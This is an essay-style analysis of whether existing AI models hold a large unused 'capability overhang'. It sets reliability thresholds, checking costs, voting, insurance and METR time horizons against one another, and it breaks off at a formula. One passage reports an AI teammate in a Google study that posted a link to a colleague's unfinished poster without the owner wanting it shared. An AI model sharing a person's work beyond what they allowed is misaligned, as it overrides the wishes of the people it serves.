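# Reliability thresholds and the size of the backlog of unused AI capability

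## The claim that AI capability is going unused, and the case against it

The backlog of unused AI capability, which the AI industry calls a "capability overhang", is the gap between what existing models can do and what people actually get out of them. Those who think the backlog is large expect wider use of today's models to bring big gains even if nobody ever trains a better one. Their critics reply that models can do much of this work in a demonstration, but not dependably enough for anyone to hand it over to them. The two sides disagree about the evidence, and they often count different things.

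The backlog is the value people could get from existing models within a stated period, minus the value they get now. Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually measure it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the model succeeds, and how bad its failures are. A model that drafts nine good contracts out of ten has the capability to draft contracts. Whether a law firm can rely on it depends on what is wrong with the tenth, whether anyone can tell which one is bad, and how the firm uses the model. Assistance means that a person checks the output before it takes effect, and automation means that nobody does. An error rate that is a nuisance in assistance can therefore be ruinous in automation. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to more users and deeper uses, including the reorganisation of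 work around it.

The size of the backlog matters to the debate over whether to slow or halt the training of the most capable ("frontier") models. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adjust, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two months later Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on risks could keep up, though he still expected progress to "seem fast" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). A full halt would go further and leave the world with frozen models, whose trained weights no longer change, though prices, tools and users' skill may. People would lose the extra value that newer models would have brought. The larger the usable backlog, the longer they could keep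 gaining from the old models, and the less they would give up under a halt. The technology analyst Ben Thompson dislikes the case for pacing but accepts part of this logic. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he argued that slower improvement would shrink the overhang and that the leading labs would find the extra time commercially useful.

### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI made the best-known case for a large backlog in January 2026, but it described the gap in three different ways. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the overhang as the distance between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026), published three days earlier, compares what AI can do with the *value* that people, businesses and countries capture. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's programme for governments, announced *Ending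 the Capability Overhang* in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), where he wrote of an overhang between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Only the gap in value is a backlog in the sense above, but OpenAI's headline numbers concern the gap between users.

The numbers come from counting reasoning tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, and a reasoning model writes out its intermediate working before it answers, so harder questions tend to use more tokens. OpenAI calls the total a user's "thinking capabilities". Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, the user at the 95th percentile used about 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Per message, the ratio was almost 3. If both figures describe the same people, the remaining factor of roughly two and a half comes from sending more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged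 15 times the typical subscriber's total, not counting Codex, the coding tool that its engineers mainly use.

Reasoning tokens measure effort, not value. Someone who sets the model logic puzzles for fun will use far more of them than a nurse who asks it to put a discharge letter into plain English, yet the letter may well be worth more. The measure is also a ratio, so if every subscriber doubled their use, the power user would still be 7 times ahead of the typical one and the measured overhang would not change. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the measure is an "imperfect proxy", since it does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do, and that looking only at Plus subscribers probably introduces selection bias. It also argues that the figure is conservative, because it omits the heaviest users, who are on more expensive plans. That is a fair point about the spread of use, but adding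 heavier users does not show what the median subscriber would gain by imitating them.

Two other pieces of evidence in the report come closer to value. One is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The German technology site Heise was unimpressed by this kind of inference: in Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* the complaint is that nobody can derive a causal effect on productivity from OpenAI's usage figures. People whose work happens to suit the models will both use them more and save more time. Heise made a similar point about the finding that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never tried data analysis, since some of them may have no data to analyse. (It added that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI, which is true and does not make the claim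 false.)

The other piece is GDPval, OpenAI's test of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI reports that frontier models could complete about 70% of them to the level of an industry expert, and takes this as a sign that AI can "reliably solve a meaningful share" of common office tasks. But an average of 70% measures capability rather than reliability. A company that delegated all 1,320 tasks would get back roughly 400 pieces of work below expert standard, and its overall gain would depend on how easily its staff could find them.

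Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, shares OpenAI's view. He told an audience of developers and founders in June 2026 that models were "more capable than the things we're using them for". In Microsoft's summary of the talk, *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he attributes the gap to old software systems, governance, slow organisational change and the need for trust, and says that scaling up models will not solve these problems. He also called full autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream", because people will always have to oversee the systems. His remarks imply that the backlog is real but will take time to put to use, and that much of it would assist people rather than work autonomously.

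Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI at work, has made the strongest recent statement of the claim. In *The Overhang* (2026), he wrote that people are barely using the capabilities of existing models, and that two models from that autumn, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were already enough to transform large sections of the economy. He had one of them turn *Zork*, a text-only game from 1977, into a playable 3D adventure, and had the other reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues. He thought either job would have taken people weeks. But he attaches a condition, saying that the models do such work reliably "when properly guided and harnessed". He chose the projects, knew the material well enough to see where the AI went wrong, and asked for second versions. If only such users can draw on the backlog, it is smaller than it would be if everyone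 could, at least until the skill spreads.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, made the opposing case in two essays in 2025. The first, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), published in June, disputed a claim he often heard, that the systems of the day would transform the economy more than the internet had even if all AI progress stopped. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual job a person can.) Patel argued that large companies were holding back because it is hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, and that stodgy management had little to do with it.

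Patel's evidence came from his own business, where he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help write essays. One would expect a language model to do well at these jobs, which are short, self-contained and have language as both input and output, but he rated the models "5/10" at them. He thought they lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. A human editor notices what the audience likes and improves over months, whereas a model could pick up some of Patel's preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time, could "technically" rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it.

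This is one user's impression, and he didn't count errors. But it describes something the usage data can't show: a keen, well-informed customer who tries hard to use the capability and finds that it isn't worth the effort. Patel also estimated that if progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said on the podcast that we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stalled. Patel's figure is a high upper limit. Losing even a tenth of office jobs would be an enormous economic change, so one can accept his estimate and still believe in a considerable backlog.

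Patel (2025) was blunter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's modest economic effect outside coding are using "cope", a comforting excuse for missing capabilities. He compared adopting AI with hiring. Companies hire all the time, although it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and a bad hire is costly. He argued that a model that really matched a skilled worker would be far easier to take on, since it could read a firm's entire files and messages in minutes, and the firm could copy a model it had already vetted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in total. If models could do that work, firms would spend trillions on them, and AI companies' revenue was nowhere near that.

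This is a strong argument that the models of 2025 were not the equal of human employees. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that they were useful tools which most firms had not learned to use. A tool that does half of a job well and the other half badly tends to spread slowly, because someone has to split the job, rewrite the procedure and add checks between the two halves. In that case, the missing capability is one cause of the slow diffusion.

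Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar argument in reply to the June essay. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, held that models stuck at roughly their current level would still have a transformational effect, because over time people "would build around what the models can do". He added that firms had good reason not to invest heavily in fitting AI to particular jobs while the models were improving so fast. If that is right, a halt in training would bring some of the backlog within reach by removing one reason to wait. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, like Patel, doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress. But he thought that a lack of on-the-job learning was not what limited the models on most useful tasks. On programming tasks that take a person about three hours, he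 said, the models failed mostly because they were confused or were poor agents (an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor).

### Unwritten rules and unclear products

In the summer of 2025, *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (Mollick, 2025) had offered a different explanation for slow adoption. It describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams who mapped how their own company really worked. They found processes whose output nobody used, duplicated work and semi-official ways of getting things done. Firms rely on unwritten rules and unrecorded knowledge, while conventional automation needs clear rules and defined steps. Individual workers can use a chatbot for their own problems without mapping how the whole company works. A company that wants to use AI throughout its operations has to find out how those operations work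 first, which takes time however good the model is.

Mollick also offered a counterargument, the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat systems into which people have built their own understanding. If that applies here, a company may only need to define a good sales report and let an AI trained on results find its own way through the mess. But in that case a better model would overcome the obstacle, which is closer to Patel's position than to OpenAI's.

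By November 2026, executives had repeatedly told Mollick that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive while the company around them had not. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports their accounts without measurements. Mollick blames the models' poor grasp of groups and the design of the products, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. He cites a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The AI did a lot of useful work, but it also bothered senior people with minor problems and posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner had not wanted anyone to see yet.

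Both camps can cite that poster as evidence. Patel would call the model's failure to learn the unwritten rules a missing capability, since most new employees pick them up within weeks. Someone who stresses diffusion would point out that the team could have told the agent which drafts were private. One way to test the two views is to see whether adoption jumps when a firm gets a better model without reorganising, or when it reorganises around a model it already has.

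Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, doubts that either would help much with the ordinary user. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users in early 2026, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans (2026), in *How will OpenAI compete?*, called OpenAI's talk of a gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that a large market clearly wants. People who can't think of a use for a chatbot this week may not think of one when they get a better model, because a blank text box doesn't help them think of one or because a chatbot is the wrong form for what they need. His remedy is new products built on top of the models, which no one has invented yet. Such products could in principle run on a frozen model, so his argument allows for a large backlog, but he gives no reason to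 expect that training courses and government partnerships would put that capability to use.

### Three things that people call a backlog

The participants are also talking about different models. Patel's tests in June 2025 involved Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's evidence from January 2026 includes results from GPT-5.2, and Mollick's examples from September 2026 come from much more capable systems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel (2026) forecast that AI would at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said this would take at least the better part of a decade, but the speed of AI's progress in mathematics had impressed him. He has not withdrawn his judgment of what the 2025 models could do. Replying to critics later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*,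 Patel (2026) maintained that a lack of basic learning abilities still held models back at work, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

Even for one model on one date, "backlog" can refer to three quantities. Suppose a company pays for a model but its staff enter 1,000 supplier invoices a month by hand. The simplest quantity is low use, meaning that none of the invoices goes through the model. OpenAI's token counts and Evans's message counts measure this kind of backlog, but on their own they do not show that anyone is losing anything.

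Suppose the company then runs a trial and the model enters 900 of the 1,000 invoices correctly. Those 900 are tasks that the model can sometimes do, which is what benchmarks such as GDPval measure. The company can't simply count them as 900 invoices' worth of saved labour, because the 100 wrong entries look just like the right ones. Somebody has to check all 1,000, or the company has to accept that it will pay some suppliers twice.

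The value left after those costs is the usable backlog. It could be most of the clerks' time if a glance at the total is enough to catch a mistake, or nothing, despite the 900 correct entries, if checking an invoice takes about as long as entering it. Patel's transcripts seem to have been like the second case. The reliability threshold for a task is the success rate at which giving the work to a model becomes cheaper than giving it to a person, including the cost of errors and checking. Below that threshold, teaching more people to use the model doesn't increase what the company can gain from the task unless they also find a cheaper way to check the work or limit the damage from a mistake.

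## When an error-prone model is worth using

Whether a company gains by using an error-prone model for a task depends on five quantities. Let w be the cost of having a person do the task, a the cost of having the model do it, and v the cost of checking one output. Let L be the full loss from an uncaught error, including repairing the damage, redoing the work, and any refund, fine or lost customer. The success rate p is the share of tasks the model gets right.

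### The break-even formulas

Under automation the company pays a for every task, and on a fraction 1 − p of them it also suffers the loss L. Automation is therefore cheaper than a person when

a + (1 − p)L < w, which means p > 1 − (w − a)/L.

The highest error rate the company can accept is (w − a)/L, the saving on each task divided by the loss from each mistake. If a mistake costs less than the saving, the model is worth using at any success rate, which is why few people worry about a model that suggests tags for holiday photos.

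Under assistance a person checks each output and redoes the bad ones by hand. Suppose for the moment that the checker catches every error and never rejects good work. Assistance then pays when

a + v + (1 − p)w < w, which means p > (a + v)/w.

L has dropped out, because no error gets through.

Suppose a person costs $100 per task, the model $2 and a check $30. Assistance saves money if the model succeeds more than 32% of the time. Automation saves money only if the success rate is above 90.2% when an uncaught error costs $1,000, or above 99.02% when it costs $10,000. A model that is right 90% of the time is therefore good enough for assistance but just short of the threshold for automation when errors cost $1,000. To meet the threshold when they cost $10,000, it would have to make about a tenth as many errors.

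The company can still use the 90% model for assistance, checking all of its output. This lowers the average cost to $42 per task, a saving of $58. The cost of checking limits how much more a better model could save. A flawless one would save $68 per task if the company kept checking, and $98 if it stopped.

Deciding when to stop checking a model's work requires a stricter test than comparing the model with a person. Automation is cheaper than assistance only when (1 − p)(L − w) is smaller than v, which in the example requires a success rate of 96.7% at the lower loss and 99.7% at the higher. At the lower loss, an unchecked model with a success rate between 90.2% and 96.7% costs less than a person but more than a checked model, so it makes sense to keep the reviewers.

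These formulas leave out human error, which makes the required success rate too high. If people get a share q of the tasks right, and their errors cost as much as the model's, automation saves money when p > q − (w − a)/L. With clerks who are right 97% of the time, the success rate needed at the $10,000 loss falls from 99.02% to 96.02%. People often hold a machine to a higher standard than the colleague it would replace. Sometimes they have a good reason, such as a model's errors being harder to spot or to hold anyone responsible for, but then they should include the difference in L and be able to say how large it is.

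### When checking is expensive or misses errors

Whether assistance saves money depends heavily on v, the cost of a check. If a check costs $90 instead of $30, assistance needs a 92% success rate, and even a perfect model saves only $8 per task. At $98, it saves nothing. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a legal citation exists, but may have to redo the research to find out whether a memo has overlooked an important case.

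Checkers also miss things. If they catch a share d of the errors, the rest cost L each, and assistance pays when

p > 1 − (w − a − v)/(dw + (1 − d)L).

Missing one error in ten doubles the required success rate at the lower loss and nearly triples it at the higher.

| Arrangement | Loss from an uncaught error | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance, $30 check that catches every error | any | 32% |
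| Assistance, $90 check that catches every error | any | 92% |
| Assistance, $30 check that misses one error in ten | $1,000 | 64.2% |
| Assistance, $30 check that misses one error in ten | $10,000 | 93.8% |
| Automation | $1,000 | 90.2% |
| Automation | $10,000 | 99.02% |

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who decides both whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns, and each further bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The worker's best choice is all or nothing, so a small difference in checking skill can move a worker from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks.

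The worker and the employer also bear different losses. Suppose an employee would bear only $200 of the loss from a $1,000 mistake. Under the automation formula, that employee gains from passing on unchecked work once the model is right 51% of the time, but the company gains only once it is right 90.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can leave the employer worse off because some workers stop checking its output. Their result assumes perfectly rational workers, and real ones may be more conscientious or lazier. But it means a firm can have too much AI use and a backlog of unused capability at the same time, with staff delegating the wrong tasks.

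### Two published versions of the threshold

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) require that the machine cost less than the human wage and that checking its output cost less than a budget that reflects what the task is worth. They call the total of the tasks that pass both tests the verifiable share of the work that agents could do. In their model, the cost of checking rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes to learn the truth, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. It falls with experience, since a veteran can often tell early how something will turn out.

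Neither limit includes the success rate, so a model can pass both tests and still cost more than a person. Suppose a model that succeeds 90% of the time costs $2 to run and $90 to check, with a checking budget of $95. If a person redoes the failures, the average cost is $102, more than the $100 the person would cost alone. Conversely, an output that is too expensive to check may still be worth having if errors are rare or do little harm, but Catalini and colleagues treat unverified work as producing no value. Their framework is more useful for describing change over time. They expect computing power to keep cutting the cost of doing a task while human time limits how much can be checked, so that checking becomes the main constraint on growth. They also observe that the first AI products to catch on produced chat, images and short bursts of code, which people can check in seconds. That fits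 the threshold argument, though these products were also the easiest to sell to anyone with a browser.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives a threshold, R*, that seems to contradict the formulas above. R* is the reliability at which an agent becomes preferable to a chat assistant. It equals the chat assistant's reliability plus the ratio of the agent's extra burden, in time and interruptions, to the loss from a failure. When the agent is more burdensome to use, R* falls as that loss grows, whereas the threshold for automation rises.

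Both apply the same formula to different alternatives. The new option must match the reliability of the old one, adjusted by the difference in running cost divided by the loss from a failure. A model that is cheaper than a person can therefore be somewhat less reliable, while an agent that takes more of the user's time than a chatbot has to be more reliable. Both adjustments shrink as the stakes grow. When a failure would cause a very large loss, running costs hardly matter and the more reliable option is the better choice. So Alpay and Alpay give no reason to think that high-stakes work is easier to automate.

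### The sepsis alarm

Hospitals are a standard example of slow adoption. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields, and safety is one of their reasons. As Prospect magazine reports, they point to hospital tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fail in real use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The best-known tool comes from Epic, a large supplier of patient-record software, and gives each patient a risk score that can trigger an alert. (It is a conventional statistical model and not a language model.)

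In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested an AI sepsis-detection tool on 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of those, or 67%, while sending alerts for 18% of patients, according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. A later Michigan study suggested one reason why the tool had seemed more accurate than it was. On data from before the patients had received any treatment or tests, its accuracy was "no better than a coin toss", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Much of its apparent accuracy may have come from data on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

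Even the value of p was disputed. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report different success rates for the same software, and the hospital needs the rate under its own definition to judge whether the tool is worth using.

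L is very large when a patient's life is at stake. The tool was far from the threshold for automation, so a hospital that refused to let this score decide who gets treatment was not neglecting a capability it already had. In such cases, poor reliability itself slows diffusion.

The tool did, however, spread fast as an alarm. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version, and more than 100 health organisations were still using the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the alert level so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would look at four to eight patients for each real case. In return, the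 alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the site.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on who does the checking. In *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, Tarabichi, who also worked on the 2026 validation, describes a warning system that notified pharmacists. Patients got antibiotics sooner and did better, and the care team was not overwhelmed with messages. Tarabichi calls the model "merely the tool that brought the team together". This supports the diffusion side, since a better procedure can make a mediocre predictor useful, but the procedure worked because people still made the decisions.

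### From one task to many

Even if each task has a reliability threshold, the economy as a whole may not have one. If 1,000 kinds of task had thresholds spaced evenly between 50% and 100%, and a model had the same success rate on all of them, each extra percentage point of reliability would make the model worth using on another 20. If 600 of the thresholds instead lay between 98% and 99%, a model at 97% would seem disappointing, but raising its success rate to 99% would make it worth using on at least 600 more.

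The automation formula gives some idea of which picture is more likely. When an error costs ten times the saving per task, the threshold is 90%. At a hundred times it is 99%, and at a thousand times 99.9%. If about as many tasks have a cost ratio between ten and a hundred as between a hundred and a thousand, each tenfold cut in the error rate makes a similar number of new tasks worth automating. Progress is then gradual, although later gains require ever higher reliability.

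Clusters could still arise where tasks have something in common, for example if a regulator or insurer imposed one standard on a whole industry, or if many jobs depended on the same awkward step, such as authorising a payment. Even then, use would jump more than value would. A firm at the threshold saves nothing, because the model costs as much as the person. Its savings grow as reliability improves further, by $10 for every percentage point in the example with the $1,000 loss.

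The size of the backlog depends on how many tasks have reliability thresholds below what models already achieve. The threshold can be as low as 32% when the output is easy to check, so the threshold argument alone doesn't show that the backlog is small.

### Voting

The analysis so far treats p, v and L as fixed, and someone who believes in a large backlog will object that firms can change them. Even with a frozen model, a firm can run it several times, use it more selectively or limit the damage it does.

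The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. For an odd number n of independent attempts, each correct with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With three attempts this comes to 3p² − 2p³, so a 90% model reaches 97.2%. Five attempts give 99.1% and seven give 99.7%. In the running example three attempts cost $6, and automation at the $1,000 loss goes from losing $2 per task to saving $66. Seven attempts cost $14 and make automation pay even at the $10,000 loss, with a saving of about $59. If errors were independent, cheap computing would buy almost any reliability one liked, provided the model was right more often than not.

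A model's errors usually aren't independent from one vote to the next. Suppose the 90% model misreads 8 invoices in every 100 each time it sees them, because the layout misleads it, and makes only occasional slips on the other 92. Three votes then bring it to 91.9%, instead of the 97.2% expected if errors were independent, and the saving at the $1,000 loss is $13 instead of $66. Even a thousand votes would not take it past 92%. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with more samples from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. This can also work in the model's favour, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers vary widely.

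For N voters whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent votes is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). If ρ is 0.5, any number of voters is worth at most two independent votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about variance, which levels off as voters are added, and recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of counting votes.

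Combining models from different companies may improve accuracy only slightly. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek make predictions about shares. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone. Had the models been independent, it would have reached 64.9%. Their correlation was 0.96, so the three votes were worth only 1.03 independent votes. Share prices are an extreme case, since the same unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some of that gap must come from giving weaker models a vote, but models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

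Agreement is an unsafe sign of correctness for the same reason. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) concerns cases in which a model repeats one wrong answer across many samples. Voting can't fix these errors, and a manager who treats unanimity as confidence will accept them. Voting suits tasks that the model can do but occasionally gets wrong, with short answers that a program can compare. For example, it can help with copying figures out of forms if the errors are occasional slips, but is unlikely to help if the model misinterprets the form.

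### Checking each step

Voting becomes much more effective when a task can be divided into very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes over a million moves, so a model that got 99.9% of them right would still make about a thousand mistakes.

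Meyerson and colleagues sampled at least three answers for every move, discarded those that showed signs of trouble, and kept sampling until one answer won the vote. The system finished without a single error. This can work because voting makes errors much rarer. If a model picks the right move 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, a wrong move wins about once in a million steps. At 99.9%, it wins about once in a billion. In the experiment, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts. A few moves needed more rounds than the rest, which the researchers acknowledge could be concerning. If a model favours the wrong answer on even one such move, taking more votes will make that answer more likely to win.

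This is good evidence that a fixed model can be made far more dependable than its raw error rate suggests, but the task suited the method. The puzzle has a known procedure, every move has one right answer, and the whole state of the game fits into a line of text. Reconciling two ledgers entry by entry and converting thousands of records to a new format are similar tasks. In a merger negotiation or a marketing plan, much of the difficulty is deciding what the steps should be, and there would be nothing definite to vote on.

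### Releasing only the safer answers

A firm can also let the model answer when it is likely to be right and send everything else to a person. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one AI component writes an answer and another scores it. If the answer scores below a threshold set by the firm, the system tries again, up to a number of rounds the firm also sets. Raising the threshold does not always reduce errors among the released answers, so the firm can't just keep raising it until the error rate is acceptable.

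In their method, human experts first grade the answers that different rules for skipping review would have released on pilot tasks. The firm then adopts the rule that releases the most work among those whose error rate a statistical test shows to be below its limit. On questions about financial reports, with a 5% error limit, the share of tasks released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17% as the experts graded more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the tasks.

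With the earlier prices, and leaving out the experts' grading, this would save about 19% of the labour cost if an error costs $1,000. At $10,000 it would lose money, because the break-even error rate is then 0.98% and the released answers are wrong slightly more often than that. To show with 95% confidence that a single rule errs less than 5% of the time, an expert has to grade 59 answers and find no mistakes. Showing that it errs less than 0.98% of the time takes 305 answers with no mistakes, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

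Selective release therefore suits frequent, uniform work with moderate losses, where checking everything would be too expensive: routine insurance claims, say, or standard questions from customers. Rare, high-stakes decisions never produce enough cases to grade. A halt in training would help in one respect, since the guarantee holds only while the model and the scorer stay the same, and every upgrade means a new round of grading. But the incoming tasks can change as well. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) builds this into its analysis of automation costs: once conditions have drifted, the same reported confidence hides a higher risk of error. (How well the confidence of current agents matches their real success rate is a separate, empirical matter.)

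### Limiting and insuring the loss

Lowering L can help as much as raising p. If a firm can cut the damage from an error from $10,000 to $1,000, the threshold for automation falls from 99.02% to 90.2% with no change to the model. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the damage through the design of the computer systems in which agents work. An agent would act on a separate copy of the data, and the firm could inspect the result before accepting it or roll it back afterwards. They claim that higher average reliability does not increase adoption as long as a catastrophe remains plausible. That is too strong as a general rule, since many hospitals adopted an unreliable sepsis alarm, but it is more convincing for agents that can delete a production database. Rollback works for database edits, code and drafts, but a bank transfer or a filed tax return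 is much harder to reverse.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that automation is acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and whatever risk remains with the firm. The paper distinguishes insurance, which moves a loss to someone else, from controls such as human review, which prevent it. A premium has to cover the average loss plus a margin for the worst cases, so insurance cannot make a task worth automating if errors cost more than the model saves. At a 98% success rate and a $10,000 loss, the average loss is $200 per task, and no insurer will cover that for less than the $98 saving.

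Insurance can help a firm that would gain on average but couldn't survive a large loss. If one task in a thousand goes wrong and costs $50,000, the average loss is only $50 per task, but a small business may be right to refuse the risk. With a premium of $65, the total cost per task is $67, still a third less than paying a person. Xu and colleagues think that insurers could price such risks only for agents with a defined role, limited permissions and a record of comparable work. In a simulated portfolio, pricing by what the agent did and for whom cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. On 1,000 records of real coding agents, controls triggered by the same information reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers generated the losses from rules they wrote, because insurers have no claims history for such agents yet.

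Correlated errors also make a model harder to insure. An insurer can absorb a thousand unrelated accidents, but if a thousand customers run the same flawed model, their claims may all arrive in one week. Taking on more customers doesn't reduce that risk, so the insurer has to cap its payouts, exclude such failures or get backing from a larger institution.

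## How errors add up over long tasks

The break-even formulas take the success rate as given, but a model succeeds less often as its tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. How much work a firm can hand over therefore depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Researchers know this rate of decline fairly well around a 50% success rate, but very poorly at the success rates usually required for work that no one checks.

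### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publishes the standard measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, a program scores them, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone.

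Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. For GPT-5, released that August, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 the doubling time had been about seven months.

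The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR has no valid measured human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January set and uses an expert's value instead. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured times. The paper also found that, for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

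METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. But unchecked work often needs a success rate that high, so people have tried to estimate the 99% horizon from the shape of the curve.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from the study of survival times. An agent's hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose that every part of a task must succeed and that the hazard rate is a constant h for each minute the task would take a person. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

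S(t) = e^(−ht).

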